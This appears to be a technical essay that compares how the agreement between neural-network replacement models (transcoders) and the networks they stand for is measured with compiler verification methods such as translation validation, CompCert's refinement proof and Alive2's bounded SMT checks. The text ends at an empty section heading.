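# Translation validation and formal equivalence checking for replacement models of neural networks

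## Replacement models and how their agreement with the network is measured today

Translation validation is a technique from compiler research. Each time a compiler turns a source program into machine code, a separate checker tries to prove that the machine code does only what the source program allows. Formal equivalence checking is the broader name for methods that prove, rather than test on examples, that two programs or circuits compute the same thing. Researchers who study neural networks have a similar need. They build replacement models, which are simpler models that take over some or all of a network's computation so that people can read it, and use them to draw conclusions about the network. Those conclusions hold only so far as the two models agree. Researchers currently estimate that agreement by running both models on sampled inputs and averaging the difference.

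### From a network layer to a replacement model

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and passes the new vector on. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments over a large body of data, so no one specifies what a given layer is for.

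Most of the replacement models discussed here stand in for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, which every layer adds to. Each layer consists mainly of attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer gives every possible next token a score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities.

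An MLP's formula is short, but its neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys a widely held explanation, which is that a network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as being written in French) than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap.

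A transcoder avoids the overlap by using a wide layer in which few units are active at a time. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, give a compact version:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP. The vector $z$ has one entry per transcoder feature, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The output $\hat{y}$ approximates the MLP's true output $y$. Training adjusts the matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ until the squared distance between $y$ and $\hat{y}$ is small over a large sample of inputs. Because few features are active on any one input, a person can try to name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

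The best-known replacement models come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained them for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, with up to 10 million and 30 million features respectively. Their replacement model is the original network with every MLP output swapped for its reconstruction and attention left unchanged. For their chess network, Lin and colleagues also replaced the attention layers, using a separate kind of sparse substitute.

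Swapping every layer at once is a hard test because each transcoder is trained on vectors from the original network but, in the replacement model, receives vectors distorted by earlier reconstructions. These errors can compound from layer to layer.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their work as reverse engineering, and the closest parallel in ordinary software is decompiling. A compiler turns readable source code into machine code, and a decompiler tries to recover readable code when the source is missing. A trained network is like the machine code in that it runs and is exact, but hardly anyone can read it. The replacement model is like the decompiled code. The parallel is imperfect, partly because a network has no lost source program. A decompiler also translates instructions with documented meanings, and a mismatch between its output and the original is a bug, whereas a transcoder is a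 statistical fit that nobody expects to match exactly. Both fields still need to check whether the readable version does what the unreadable one does. Compiler researchers have ways to do this, such as CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of refinement, meaning that every behaviour of the compiled program is one the source allowed.

### The measures in use

Researchers compare a network with its replacement either inside, layer by layer, or at the output. Reconstruction error is the inside measure. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, state it as the fraction of variance unexplained at layer $l$:

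$$\text{FVU}^l = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^l - \hat{y}^l \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y^l - \bar{y}^l \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{y}^l$ is the layer's average output. A value of zero means a perfect reconstruction on the sample, and a value of 100% means that the transcoder does no better than a constant.

Researchers commonly use three measures to compare the outputs of a network and its replacement. The rise in loss is the replacement's cross-entropy loss minus the network's, where cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. KL divergence compares the models' full probability distributions over the next token. If the network gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the replacement gives it $Q(t)$, the divergence is $\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same.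 Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models give the highest score to the same token.

A replacement can score well on one of these three measures and badly on another. The rise in loss can be zero even if the models' predictions differ everywhere, because the replacement can be worse on some tokens and better on others by the same total amount. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the network gives them 51% and 49% and the replacement gives them 49% and 51%, the models disagree on the top token although the KL divergence is under 0.001. If the network gives them 99% and 1% and the replacement gives them 51% and 49%, the models agree on the top token but the KL divergence is about 0.6.

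### Figures from 2025 and 2026

With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model, the replacement model matched the network's top token on 50% of prompts. The prompts came from the Pile, a public text collection, with the books removed. They kept only tokens that the network predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial ones. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

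Later work on open models has reached roughly the same range. Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer open model Qwen3-8B-Base. Averaged over layers, it left 27.07% of the variance unexplained on held-out tokens from the training mixture of ordinary text, reasoning traces and instruction data. The layers differed widely. In layers 15 to 19, a variant with a fixed budget of features per layer left over 40% unexplained, and the improved method reduced this by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Transcoders trained with *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, left about 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

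Unexplained variance falls slowly as dictionaries grow. Zhuo and colleagues found that it fell in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of features per layer, so doubling $m$ cut it by about 11%. If the same law held well beyond the fourfold range they measured, halving the unexplained variance by increasing $m$ alone would take a dictionary about 76 times as large. On that evidence, larger dictionaries seem unlikely to bring it near zero soon.

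Figures for top-1 agreement span a much wider range, mostly because the inputs differ. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes sparse adapters that make a base model behave like R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it with extra training in reasoning. Over 5 million tokens sampled from the reasoning model, the adapted model picked a different top token 9.2% of the time, close to the 8.5% achieved by fully fine-tuning the MLPs. But even the base model with no adapter differed on only 39.2% of tokens, because much of any text is easy to predict. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report 98.7% agreement for a replacement of the small Qwen-3 0.6B, on prompts for a narrow memory task with a fixed answer format. The figures of 50%, 91% and 99% are not a record of progress, because the lowest comes from a sample that deliberately leaves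 out the easy tokens and the highest from a task that allows few sensible continuations.

How much of the network is replaced matters as much. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), a transcoder that replaced a single matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 raised the loss by only 0.0005. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that the image model ViT-B/32 performed close to the original when transcoders replaced the late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer at every position. *DifFRACT* (2026) tests whole-network replacement on image generators by swapping all 32 MLPs at every step of generation and comparing the results on 512 prompts.

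Low reconstruction error does not guarantee close outputs, so the two need to be measured separately. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a replacement for Gemma 3 4B by keeping the network's own most active neurons and training one linear map to correct the result. This replacement had a lower KL divergence from the network than transcoders did, but a much higher reconstruction error. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. In the adapter experiments, when the researchers dropped one term from the training objective, the error in the hidden vectors stayed low, but the KL divergence rose substantially once they mixed adapted layers with layers of the target.

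### Averages over sampled inputs

For each of these measures, researchers draw inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from some collection, compute a difference between network and replacement on each, and report the mean (or a ratio of means). The result depends on the collection, and sometimes on exclusions from it that are easy to miss. Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens whose internal vectors are more than 20 times the average length, in evaluation as well as in training, and almost all of these are the first token of a text. The exclusion is sensible for training, but it means that the 27.07% does not cover first tokens.

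A mean also gives little information about rare inputs. If a replacement model disagrees badly with its network on one input in a thousand, a test on 100 random inputs will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Rare and odd inputs are often the ones that matter to people who study networks for safety. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled capitals, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Their transcoder reconstructed so little on the scrambled tokens that they could not trace where the refusal came from. They also warn that a transcoder with zero error on its training distribution might still have learned a fundamentally different function, with large errors elsewhere.

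### The local replacement model

A full replacement model often disagrees with the original network, so researchers who want to explain one particular output use a corrected version, the local replacement model. They run the original network on a prompt $p$ and store the attention patterns, the scaling factors used to normalise vectors, and the transcoder's error at each layer and position, $e^l = y^l(p) - \hat{y}^l(p)$. The local model uses the stored patterns and factors and adds the stored error to each reconstruction. On $p$, $\hat{y}^l(p) + e^l = y^l(p)$, so every internal value and every output matches the original exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, compares this exact match on one prompt with the full replacement's match of only about 50%.

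The exact match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence of quality. A transcoder whose features never activated would match equally well, because the stored error would then be the whole MLP output. The stored errors are also constants computed for $p$, so they are no longer the right corrections if even one word changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

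Researchers judge a local replacement model by how much of the influence on its output comes through the features rather than from the stored errors. They draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output, and whose edges are the direct linear effects of one node on another. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale those into each node to sum to one, which gives a matrix $\hat{A}$. The sum $B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$ gives the total weight of all paths between any two nodes. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error term, and the replacement score is the share of the weight that ends at a token. For Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues report an average score of 0.617 over 100 prompts, which they filtered much as Ameisen and colleagues had. About 38% of the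 influence on the output therefore starts from error terms, which no one can interpret.

Another check is to disturb both models in the same way and compare how they respond. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and that the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Their explanation of a single output is thus exact for the undisturbed model and only approximate for small disturbances.

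### Tests, bounded proofs and unbounded proofs

All the methods described so far are tests, which run both models on chosen inputs and compare the results. A test can expose a disagreement and can support an estimate for other inputs drawn in the same way, but it cannot rule out disagreement on untested inputs. A bounded proof covers every input within a stated limit, but none beyond it. An unbounded proof covers every input that the programs accept.

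Suppose two programs each add up a list of 32-bit numbers. A tester might run both on a thousand lists. A bounded proof might cover all lists of up to eight numbers. There are $2^{256}$ lists of exactly eight, too many to run, so the checker must treat the numbers as unknowns and reason about formulas. An unbounded proof would cover lists of any length, usually by showing that if the programs agree on a list, they still agree when one more number is added.

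The simplest way to get a bounded result for a replacement model is to test every input in a finite domain. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by looking at all 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. Running the network and the full replacement on all of these prompts would show exactly where they agree on that domain, provided that the computer's arithmetic gives the same results on every run. Testing every input quickly becomes infeasible as prompts get longer, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens.

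A replacement model that picks a different token from its network half the time on ordinary text is not equivalent to that network. Given a claim that they are equivalent, a sound checker (one that never accepts a false claim) would return a counterexample. A claim that could pass would need a narrower domain or a tolerance. For example, it could state that the two models' scores differ by at most some $\varepsilon$ on every input in a stated set. The local replacement model already satisfies an extreme version of this claim, with a tolerance of zero and a domain of one prompt.

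Whether stronger evidence than average agreement is worth the effort depends on how the replacement model is used. Ameisen and colleagues mostly treat their graphs as a source of hypotheses, which they then test by intervening on the original network, and average agreement may well be enough for that. It is not enough for someone who concludes from a replacement model that the network never does a certain thing, since one unsampled input could prove them wrong. For that use, it is an open question whether a replacement model should come with a machine-checkable statement of how and where it agrees with its network, and whether anyone can produce such a statement for a large enough set of inputs to be useful.

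## Translation validation and CompCert: checking each compilation

Compiler researchers faced a similar question in the 1990s, when they wanted to guarantee that compiled programs were correct. Proving a whole compiler correct is a very large task, and any later change to the compiler means redoing the proof. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman observed in *Translation Validation* (1998) that such a proof therefore tends to freeze the compiler's design. They proposed translation validation, which checks each run of the compiler instead of proving the compiler itself correct. The checker, or validator, examines only the source program and the compiled program (the target), so it doesn't matter how the compiler produced the target.

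That independence makes the method interesting for replacement models. No one is likely to prove that training always yields a faithful transcoder, but someone could check each transcoder after training.

Pnueli and colleagues wrote their validator for a specialised compiler with very regular output. Necula's *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (2000) applied the idea to GCC, a C compiler in general use. GCC transforms a program in a series of passes, each making one kind of change, and Necula's validator compared the program before and after each pass. Because the method needs no help from the compiler, researchers could later use it on the compiled binary of seL4, an operating-system kernel.

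### What a validator consists of

A validator needs a formal semantics for both languages, which is a mathematical definition of the steps a program can take. Pnueli and colleagues described both programs as transition systems. A transition system has a set of variables, a condition on the starting state, a relation that links each state to its possible next states, and a list of the variables an outside observer can see. They needed this common form because one step in their source language, SIGNAL, which is used for control systems, updates all the variables together, while the generated C code takes several statements to do the same work.

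The validator also needs a definition of a correct implementation. Requiring both programs to behave identically on every input is too strict, because languages often leave some choices to the compiler. C, for instance, allows several orders of evaluation within an expression, and each compiler picks one. Compiler researchers therefore mostly require only refinement, which means that the target program may have fewer behaviours than the source but no new ones.

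Much of that freedom comes from undefined behaviour, which is the result of operations, such as dividing an integer by zero, after which the language places no requirement on the program. An optimisation may replace undefined behaviour with defined behaviour, but not the reverse. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give an example from LLVM, another widely used compiler. The source function returns $x$ divided by $y$. The target returns 8888 if $y$ is zero and $x$ divided by $y$ otherwise. The target refines the source, because any behaviour is allowed when the source divides by zero. With the roles swapped, the refinement fails, because the new target has no definite result for $y = 0$ and the new source does.

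A neural network gives one output for each input, so exact refinement between a network and its replacement would require equal outputs on every input, and any difference between them has to be allowed by a stated tolerance.

A validator can show that refinement holds by using a simulation relation, which matches states of the source with states of the target. Necula defines it as a set of triples $(PC_S, PC_T, \bar{E})$, where $PC_S$ is a point in the source, $PC_T$ is a point in the target, and $\bar{E}$ is a list of equations between the variables of the two programs. Necula's relation is correct if, whenever the two programs start from a matched pair of points in states that satisfy the equations, they make the same function calls with the same arguments and memory contents, and return the same results. This equivalence is stricter than refinement, but it suits passes that only rearrange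 the inside of a function.

Pnueli and colleagues split the last part, the program that accepts or rejects, into an analyser and a much smaller proof checker. The analyser searches for a proof of refinement and writes it out as a script, which the proof checker examines. As long as the proof checker and the semantics are right, a mistake in the analyser can cause a rejection but not a false acceptance. They kept the proof checker simple enough that a person could almost verify it by reading. When the analyser cannot match the programs, it produces a counterexample, a run on which the target does something that the source does not allow.

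### A computation moved out of a loop

The program on the left below adds the product of $a$ and $b$ to a total $n$ times. It recomputes the product on every iteration, although $a$ and $b$ never change. An optimising compiler would compute it once, before the loop, as on the right. Suppose all variables are machine integers and multiplication wraps around on overflow, so it never fails.

```
Source                      Target

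i = 0                       j = 0
sum = 0                     s = 0
                            u = a * b
while i < n:                while j < n:
    t = a * b                   s = s + u
    sum = sum + t               j = j + 1
    i = i + 1
return sum                  return s
```

A simulation relation for this pair needs three entries:

| Point in source | Point in target | What must hold there |
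|---|---|---|
| start | start | $a$, $b$ and $n$ have the same values in both programs |
| loop test | loop test | the same, and $i = j$, $sum = s$, $u = a \times b$ |
| return | return | $sum = s$ |

With $a = 3$, $b = 4$ and $n = 2$, the programs reach the loop test three times, in these matched states:

| Visit to the loop test | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $i=0$, $sum=0$ | $j=0$, $s=0$, $u=12$ |
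| 2 | $i=1$, $sum=12$ | $j=1$, $s=12$, $u=12$ |
| 3 | $i=2$, $sum=24$ | $j=2$, $s=24$, $u=12$ |

The relation does not mention $t$. The source recomputes $t$ before each use, so an old value of $t$ cannot affect anything.

For each entry, the checker assumes that the conditions hold and follows both programs, without using particular numbers, until they reach another matched pair of points. From the start to the loop test, the source sets $i$ and $sum$ to 0, and the target sets $j$ and $s$ to 0 and $u$ to $a \times b$, so the conditions in the middle row hold.

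At the loop test, both programs take the same branch because $i = j$ and $n$ is the same for both. If they enter the loop, the source's total becomes $sum + a \times b$ and the target's becomes $s + u$, which are equal by the assumptions. Both counters go up by one, and $a$, $b$ and $u$ do not change, so the conditions hold again at the next loop test. If the programs leave the loop, they return $sum$ and $s$, which are equal. By induction, the two programs agree for every $a$, $b$ and $n$, including values of $n$ too large to test.

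The check fails if a division replaces the multiplication, because the path from start to loop test then contains an undefined operation in the target and none in the source. A counterexample is $n = 0$, $b = 0$, where the source returns 0 without entering the loop but the target divides by zero before it reaches the loop test. The compiler can repair this by testing whether $n$ is positive before doing the division. In Necula's worked example, the compiled program has such a test before it reads a global variable that the source read in every iteration.

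Finding a simulation relation is harder than checking one, which is fairly mechanical. Pnueli and colleagues could construct theirs automatically because their compiler always generated a loop of the same shape. Necula suggests that a compiler could write out the relation as it works, but he did not want to modify GCC, so his validator had to infer it. The validator first matched branches in the two programs heuristically, using information such as the serial numbers that GCC gives to instructions. It then ran each block on symbols instead of values. For example, if two blocks compute $5 + i$ and $i \times 5$ in different orders and then add the results, symbolic evaluation gives $(5 + i) + (i \times 5)$ for both. Finally, the validator collected the equations that had to hold and tried to eliminate them by simplification.

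Necula's validator needed the same rules of algebra and memory that GCC uses. In his example, a loop reads a global variable and writes to an array, and moving the read is correct only if the writes never overwrite that variable. GCC and the validator both assume that they don't. Necula notes that this assumption could be false, because nothing checks the array index against the array's bounds. A validator cannot detect errors in an assumption it shares with the compiler.

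### CompCert's theorem

CompCert, a C compiler intended for critical embedded software such as avionics, combines translation validation with a proof about the compiler itself. Leroy and his collaborators wrote most of it in Coq, a proof assistant that helps people construct proofs and then re-checks every step with a small kernel. The Coq code took about three person-years and came to 42,000 lines, 76% of which were the proof of correctness (Leroy, 2009, *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*).

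The main theorem concerns observable behaviour. As CompCert's *Context and motivations* explains, this covers whether a program terminates, runs forever or stops on an error, together with a trace of its input and output. It leaves out running time and memory use, so a compiled program could be far slower than expected without violating the theorem. Write $S \Downarrow B$ when program $S$ can execute with behaviour $B$, and let Wrong be the set of behaviours that run into an undefined operation. CompCert's *Module Complements*, part of the annotated proof, states the refinement theorem, which in this notation is as follows. For all source programs $S$ and compiled programs $C$, if

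$$\text{Comp}(S) = \text{OK}(C) \quad\text{and}\quad \forall B,\; S \Downarrow B \Rightarrow B \notin \text{Wrong},$$

then

$$\forall B,\; C \Downarrow B \Rightarrow S \Downarrow B.$$

The theorem's first condition is that compilation succeeds. As Leroy points out, a compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem. The proof therefore does not guarantee that CompCert will compile a given program, only that it will not silently produce wrong code.

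The condition on $S$ is that no execution of the source has undefined behaviour. CompCert does not establish this, so the programmer has to, usually with a separate analysis tool. If the source does have undefined behaviour, CompCert guarantees only that each behaviour of the compiled program either is a behaviour of the source or matches one up to the point where the source goes wrong. The theorem does not constrain what the compiled program does after that point.

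The theorem also carries properties from source to target. If every execution of the source meets a specification that excludes undefined behaviour, then so does every execution of the compiled program. A proof about source code is useful only because some further argument connects it to the code that runs. Someone who proves something about a replacement model would like to transfer the result to the original network in the same way.

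### Proved passes and validated passes

For each pass, Leroy and his collaborators proved a simulation that holds for all input programs, whereas Necula's validator checked one program at a time. They showed that if the source and transformed programs are in related states and the source program takes a step, the transformed program can take one or more steps with the same input and output, and the resulting states are also related. The theorem goes in the opposite direction, from the transformed program to the source program. The simulation from source to transformed program is easier to prove because the argument can follow the source program's execution one step at a time. It is sufficient when the transformed program is deterministic, because such a program has only one behaviour for given inputs. If it can reproduce the source program's behaviour, it cannot do anything else.

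Register allocation gives an example of these relations. The original program can use any number of temporary variables, and the compiler has to assign each one to one of the processor's few registers or to a slot in memory. Let $R(r)$ be the value of temporary $r$ in the original program, $\varphi(r)$ the place assigned to it, and $R'$ the contents of those places in the transformed program. Leroy requires $R(r) = R'(\varphi(r))$ only for temporaries that are live, meaning that the program may still read their current value. If the equality had to hold for every temporary, two temporaries could hardly ever share a register.

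The assignment itself amounts to colouring a graph. Temporaries that are live at the same time must get different places, just as neighbouring nodes must get different colours. Good colouring algorithms are intricate and hard to prove correct, but checking a finished colouring is easy. In the version that Leroy describes, ordinary unproved code did the colouring, and a simple checker written in Coq then tested three conditions:

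1. Temporaries that conflict with each other have different places.
2. No temporary is in a hardware register that it conflicts with.
3. Integers and floating-point numbers are in places of the right kind.

The Coq proof covers the checker, so a bug in the colouring code can stop a compilation but cannot lead to wrong output.

Leroy calls this arrangement a verified validator. Formally, a validator is verified if there is a machine-checked proof that

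$$\forall S, C,\; \text{Validate}(S, C) = \text{true} \implies S \approx C,$$

where $\approx$ stands for the chosen notion of correctness, such as refinement. Anyone can turn an unproved compiler into a verified one by running such a validator on each output and reporting an error whenever it returns false. Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy wrote verified validators for instruction scheduling, which reorders machine instructions so that they run faster, and for lazy code motion, which moves repeated computations to where the program needs to do them only once, much as in the loop example. The saving is greatest when the transformation is complicated and the check is simple. Neither optimisation appears in the list of passes in CompCert's current documentation, so the guarantee for the present compiler rests mainly on proofs of individual passes, with validation in particular places.

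The proofs of separate passes combine into one because refinement is transitive. Suppose a source program $S$ has no undefined behaviour and compiles to an intermediate program $I$, which compiles to $C$. Every behaviour of $I$ is a behaviour of $S$, so $I$ has no undefined behaviour. The guarantee for the next pass therefore applies to $I$, and every behaviour of $C$ is a behaviour of $I$ and hence of $S$. CompCert's *Module Compiler* combines 21 passes in this way, six of them optional. Adding passes does not weaken the guarantee. If each pass preserved behaviour only up to some error, the errors could accumulate, which is a serious obstacle to layer-by-layer checks of neural networks.

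CompCert is still practical despite the proof. On Leroy's own small set of benchmarks, programs compiled with CompCert ran on average 7% slower than those compiled with GCC at its first optimisation level, and 12% slower than those compiled at its second.

### How the guarantee has held up under testing

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert along with ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Csmith avoids undefined and unspecified behaviour, so each program has only one correct output, and any disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code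 for others.

CompCert had bugs too, but they lay outside the proof. The wrong-code errors came from the front end, which turns C text into the first formally defined language and had no proof at the time. Another fault lay in the formal semantics of PowerPC assembly language, which put no limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore emit an instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof was valid for the processor as Leroy's team had described it, which differed from the real one. In this case the assembler, which turns assembly language into machine code, rejected the instruction.

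Yang and colleagues found bugs in the optimising middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, they could no longer find any wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version. This is strong evidence that the proofs work as intended, but only for the part of C that was tested. Csmith did not generate strings, dynamic memory allocation, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion or function pointers, according to a summary of the study on a programmer's blog (jifengwu2k, 2022, *Paper Reading*). CompCert's proof covers several of these features, including recursion and function pointers, but the Csmith tests did not check them.

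### What still has to be trusted

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold. Leroy lists four parts of it for CompCert: the formal semantics of C and the assembly language, the unproved parts of the compiler, the tools that turn the Coq code into a running program, and Coq itself. He worries least about Coq and calls the semantics perhaps the most delicate issue, since no proof can show that a formal definition of C matches the written standard or what programmers expect. However, the definition of the source language is only about 1,100 lines, so experts can review it, and testers can run it on examples.

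His list omits the semantics of the intermediate languages. The final theorem is stated only in terms of the source and target languages, so a mistake in an intermediate language might make a proof harder or impossible, but could not make the theorem false.

CompCert's developers estimate that about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved correct, including all the optimisations and all the code generation. The remaining 10% includes assembling, linking and some early simplification of the source.

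Necula's trusted base, by contrast, excluded the optimisations that his validator could check but included the validator itself, for which he had no proof. The validator had 10,500 lines, about as many as a single GCC pass, and about 3,000 of them solved equations. He argued that it was much easier to inspect than the compiler, partly because most of its rules directly transcribed simple laws of algebra and memory. A verified validator replaces trust in that code with trust in Coq. Anyone who checks a replacement model against its network will also have a trusted base, which will include the description of how the hardware does arithmetic.

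### Rejections and false alarms

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether one refines the other. A sound validator must therefore raise some false alarms, rejecting translations that are correct. Unless a rejection comes with a runnable counterexample, it means only that the validator could not find a proof.

A compiler can tolerate some false alarms from a validator. If the validator rejects the output of an optimisation, the compiler can try again with different settings or keep the program from before the pass, which is still correct and only somewhat slower. CompCert stops when the colouring check fails, since a failure there indicates a bug in the colouring code. The result in each case is a delay or a slower program, whereas a false acceptance would put a wrong program into use, possibly with no sign of the error.

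False alarms are a bigger problem when people have to look into each one, as they do when they use a validator to find bugs. Necula ran his validator on GCC 2.91 as it compiled its own 5,909 functions. The validator could not resolve 3.5% of the equations for the pass that removes repeated computations, 3.2% for loop optimisations, 0.1% for register allocation and 0.01% for instruction scheduling. One unresolved equation is enough to raise an alarm, and for some passes the validator raised false alarms on about 10% of functions. Checking a pass also took about four times as long as running it. On a program of about 100 lines that triggered a known bug in loop unrolling, the validator caught the bug but also raised three false alarms. Necula thought the tool would need to raise far fewer false alarms, especially for loops, before people would use it in practice.

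Later validators did better on some hard passes. The technical report *Validation of Optimizing Compilers* uses special rules for optimisations that change the structure of a loop, for which simulation relations are poorly suited, and describes a validation that uncovered a bug in a real compiler. In *Language-parametric compiler validation with application to LLVM*, Kasampalis, Park and colleagues (2021) checked LLVM's instruction selection pass, whose input and output programs are in different languages. They tested their tool, Keq, on 4,732 functions from GCC's source code that used features it supported, and it proved the translation correct for over 90% of them. Nothing suggests that most of the unproved translations were wrong.

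A researcher whose replacement model is rejected is in a worse position than a compiler whose translation is rejected, because the researcher can only fall back on the original network, which nobody could interpret. A counterexample is much more useful to the researcher than a bare rejection because it gives an input on which the explanation fails.

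## Alive2: automatic checks up to a fixed bound

Necula reported that his validator raised too many false alarms for practical use. Alive2, a later validator for LLVM, raises very few, and compiler developers use it. Berger, Briles and colleagues count more than 900 entries in LLVM's issue tracker that link to Alive2's web version (*Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, 2025). Alive2 needs no changes to the compiler and no help from the person running it. The tradeoff is that its proofs are bounded, so it can miss bugs that fall outside the bounds.

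### From two functions to one formula

LLVM's optimisation passes read and write an intermediate representation (IR), a language between source code and machine code. Alive2 compares the IR of a function before and after a pass and checks whether the second version refines the first. Lopes, Lee and colleagues describe the procedure in *Alive2* (2021).

Alive2 copies out the body of each loop a fixed number of times, which leaves two programs without loops. It turns each program into a formula for its result on an unknown input, and uses these to build a formula that is true of an input exactly when refinement fails on that input. It sends this last formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which determines whether any values make a logical formula over numbers or bit strings true and returns such values if they exist.

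If no values make the formula true, refinement holds within the bounds. If some values do, they are a counterexample, and Alive2 prints them along with the intermediate results in both versions. The check is inconclusive if Z3 runs out of time or memory. The function may also use an LLVM feature that Alive2 does not support.

### An example with overflow

Many LLVM optimisations depend on what the language leaves undefined. Division by zero is immediately undefined behaviour, but for less drastic errors LLVM has poison, a special value that marks a result as meaningless. Arithmetic on poison gives more poison, which is harmless unless the program uses it in certain ways. Branching on poison, for example, is undefined behaviour. A compiler can therefore compute a possibly poisoned value early and ignore it if the program doesn't need it.

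A signed addition in LLVM can carry a flag called `nsw` (no signed wrap), which makes the result poison if the sum is too large for its type. C compilers set this flag because C leaves signed overflow undefined. Suppose $x$ is an 8-bit signed integer, so it lies between −128 and 127, and an optimisation replaces a comparison with a constant:

```
Source                      Target

a = x + 1   (nsw)           return true
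c = a > x
return c
```

Alive2 represents each variable as a pair, a value and a flag that is true when the value is poison. If $x$ itself is an ordinary number, the source gives these pairs:

| Variable | Value | Poison when |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ | never |
| $a$ | $x + 1$, wrapped to 8 bits | $x = 127$ |
| $c$ | true if $a > x$, otherwise false | $x = 127$ |

The target's value is always true and never poison. Write $v_s, p_s$ for the value and poison flag that the source returns, and $v_t, p_t$ for those of the target. For functions like these, which have no other undefined behaviour and do not touch memory, refinement fails on an input when

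$$\neg p_s \wedge (p_t \vee v_s \neq v_t).$$

Here that formula becomes $x \neq 127 \wedge (x + 1 > x) \neq \text{true}$. It excludes $x = 127$ because the source returns poison there, and any result refines poison. For every other $x$ the sum does not wrap, so $x + 1$ is greater than $x$. No input satisfies the formula, so the rewrite is valid.

In the reverse direction, the source returns true and the target does the addition and the comparison. Here $p_s$ is always false, and the formula becomes $x = 127 \vee (x+1 > x) \neq \text{true}$. Z3 can satisfy this with $x = 127$, where the source returns true and the target returns poison. The rewrite is not a refinement because it can make a program less defined.

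Without the `nsw` flag, the original rewrite is also wrong, with the same counterexample. The sum $127 + 1$ wraps around to −128, so the comparison gives false, and the rewrite would change that result to true.

LLVM also has undef, an unspecified value that can differ each time the program reads it. If $a$ is undef, $a + a$ can be odd, because the two reads may give different numbers, whereas $2 \times a$ is always even. A compiler may therefore rewrite $a + a$ as $2 \times a$ but not the reverse. To handle such cases, Alive2 has to consider every choice the two functions could make internally. Let $N_s$ and $N_t$ stand for those choices. Leaving aside preconditions, and giving both functions the same input $I$, the target refines the source if, for every $I$ and every output $O$,

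$$\big(\exists N_t.\; f_t(I, N_t) = O\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(\exists N_s.\; f_s(I, N_s) \sqsupseteq O\big),$$

where $\sqsupseteq$ means "is refined by". To refute this, Z3 must find an input and a target output that no choice in the source could justify, which is harder than finding one bad input. Alive2 splits the problem into seven smaller queries, which check separately for undefined behaviour, poison, undef, unequal values and differences in memory, among other things. Smaller queries are easier for Z3 and lead to more specific error messages.

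### What each bound can hide

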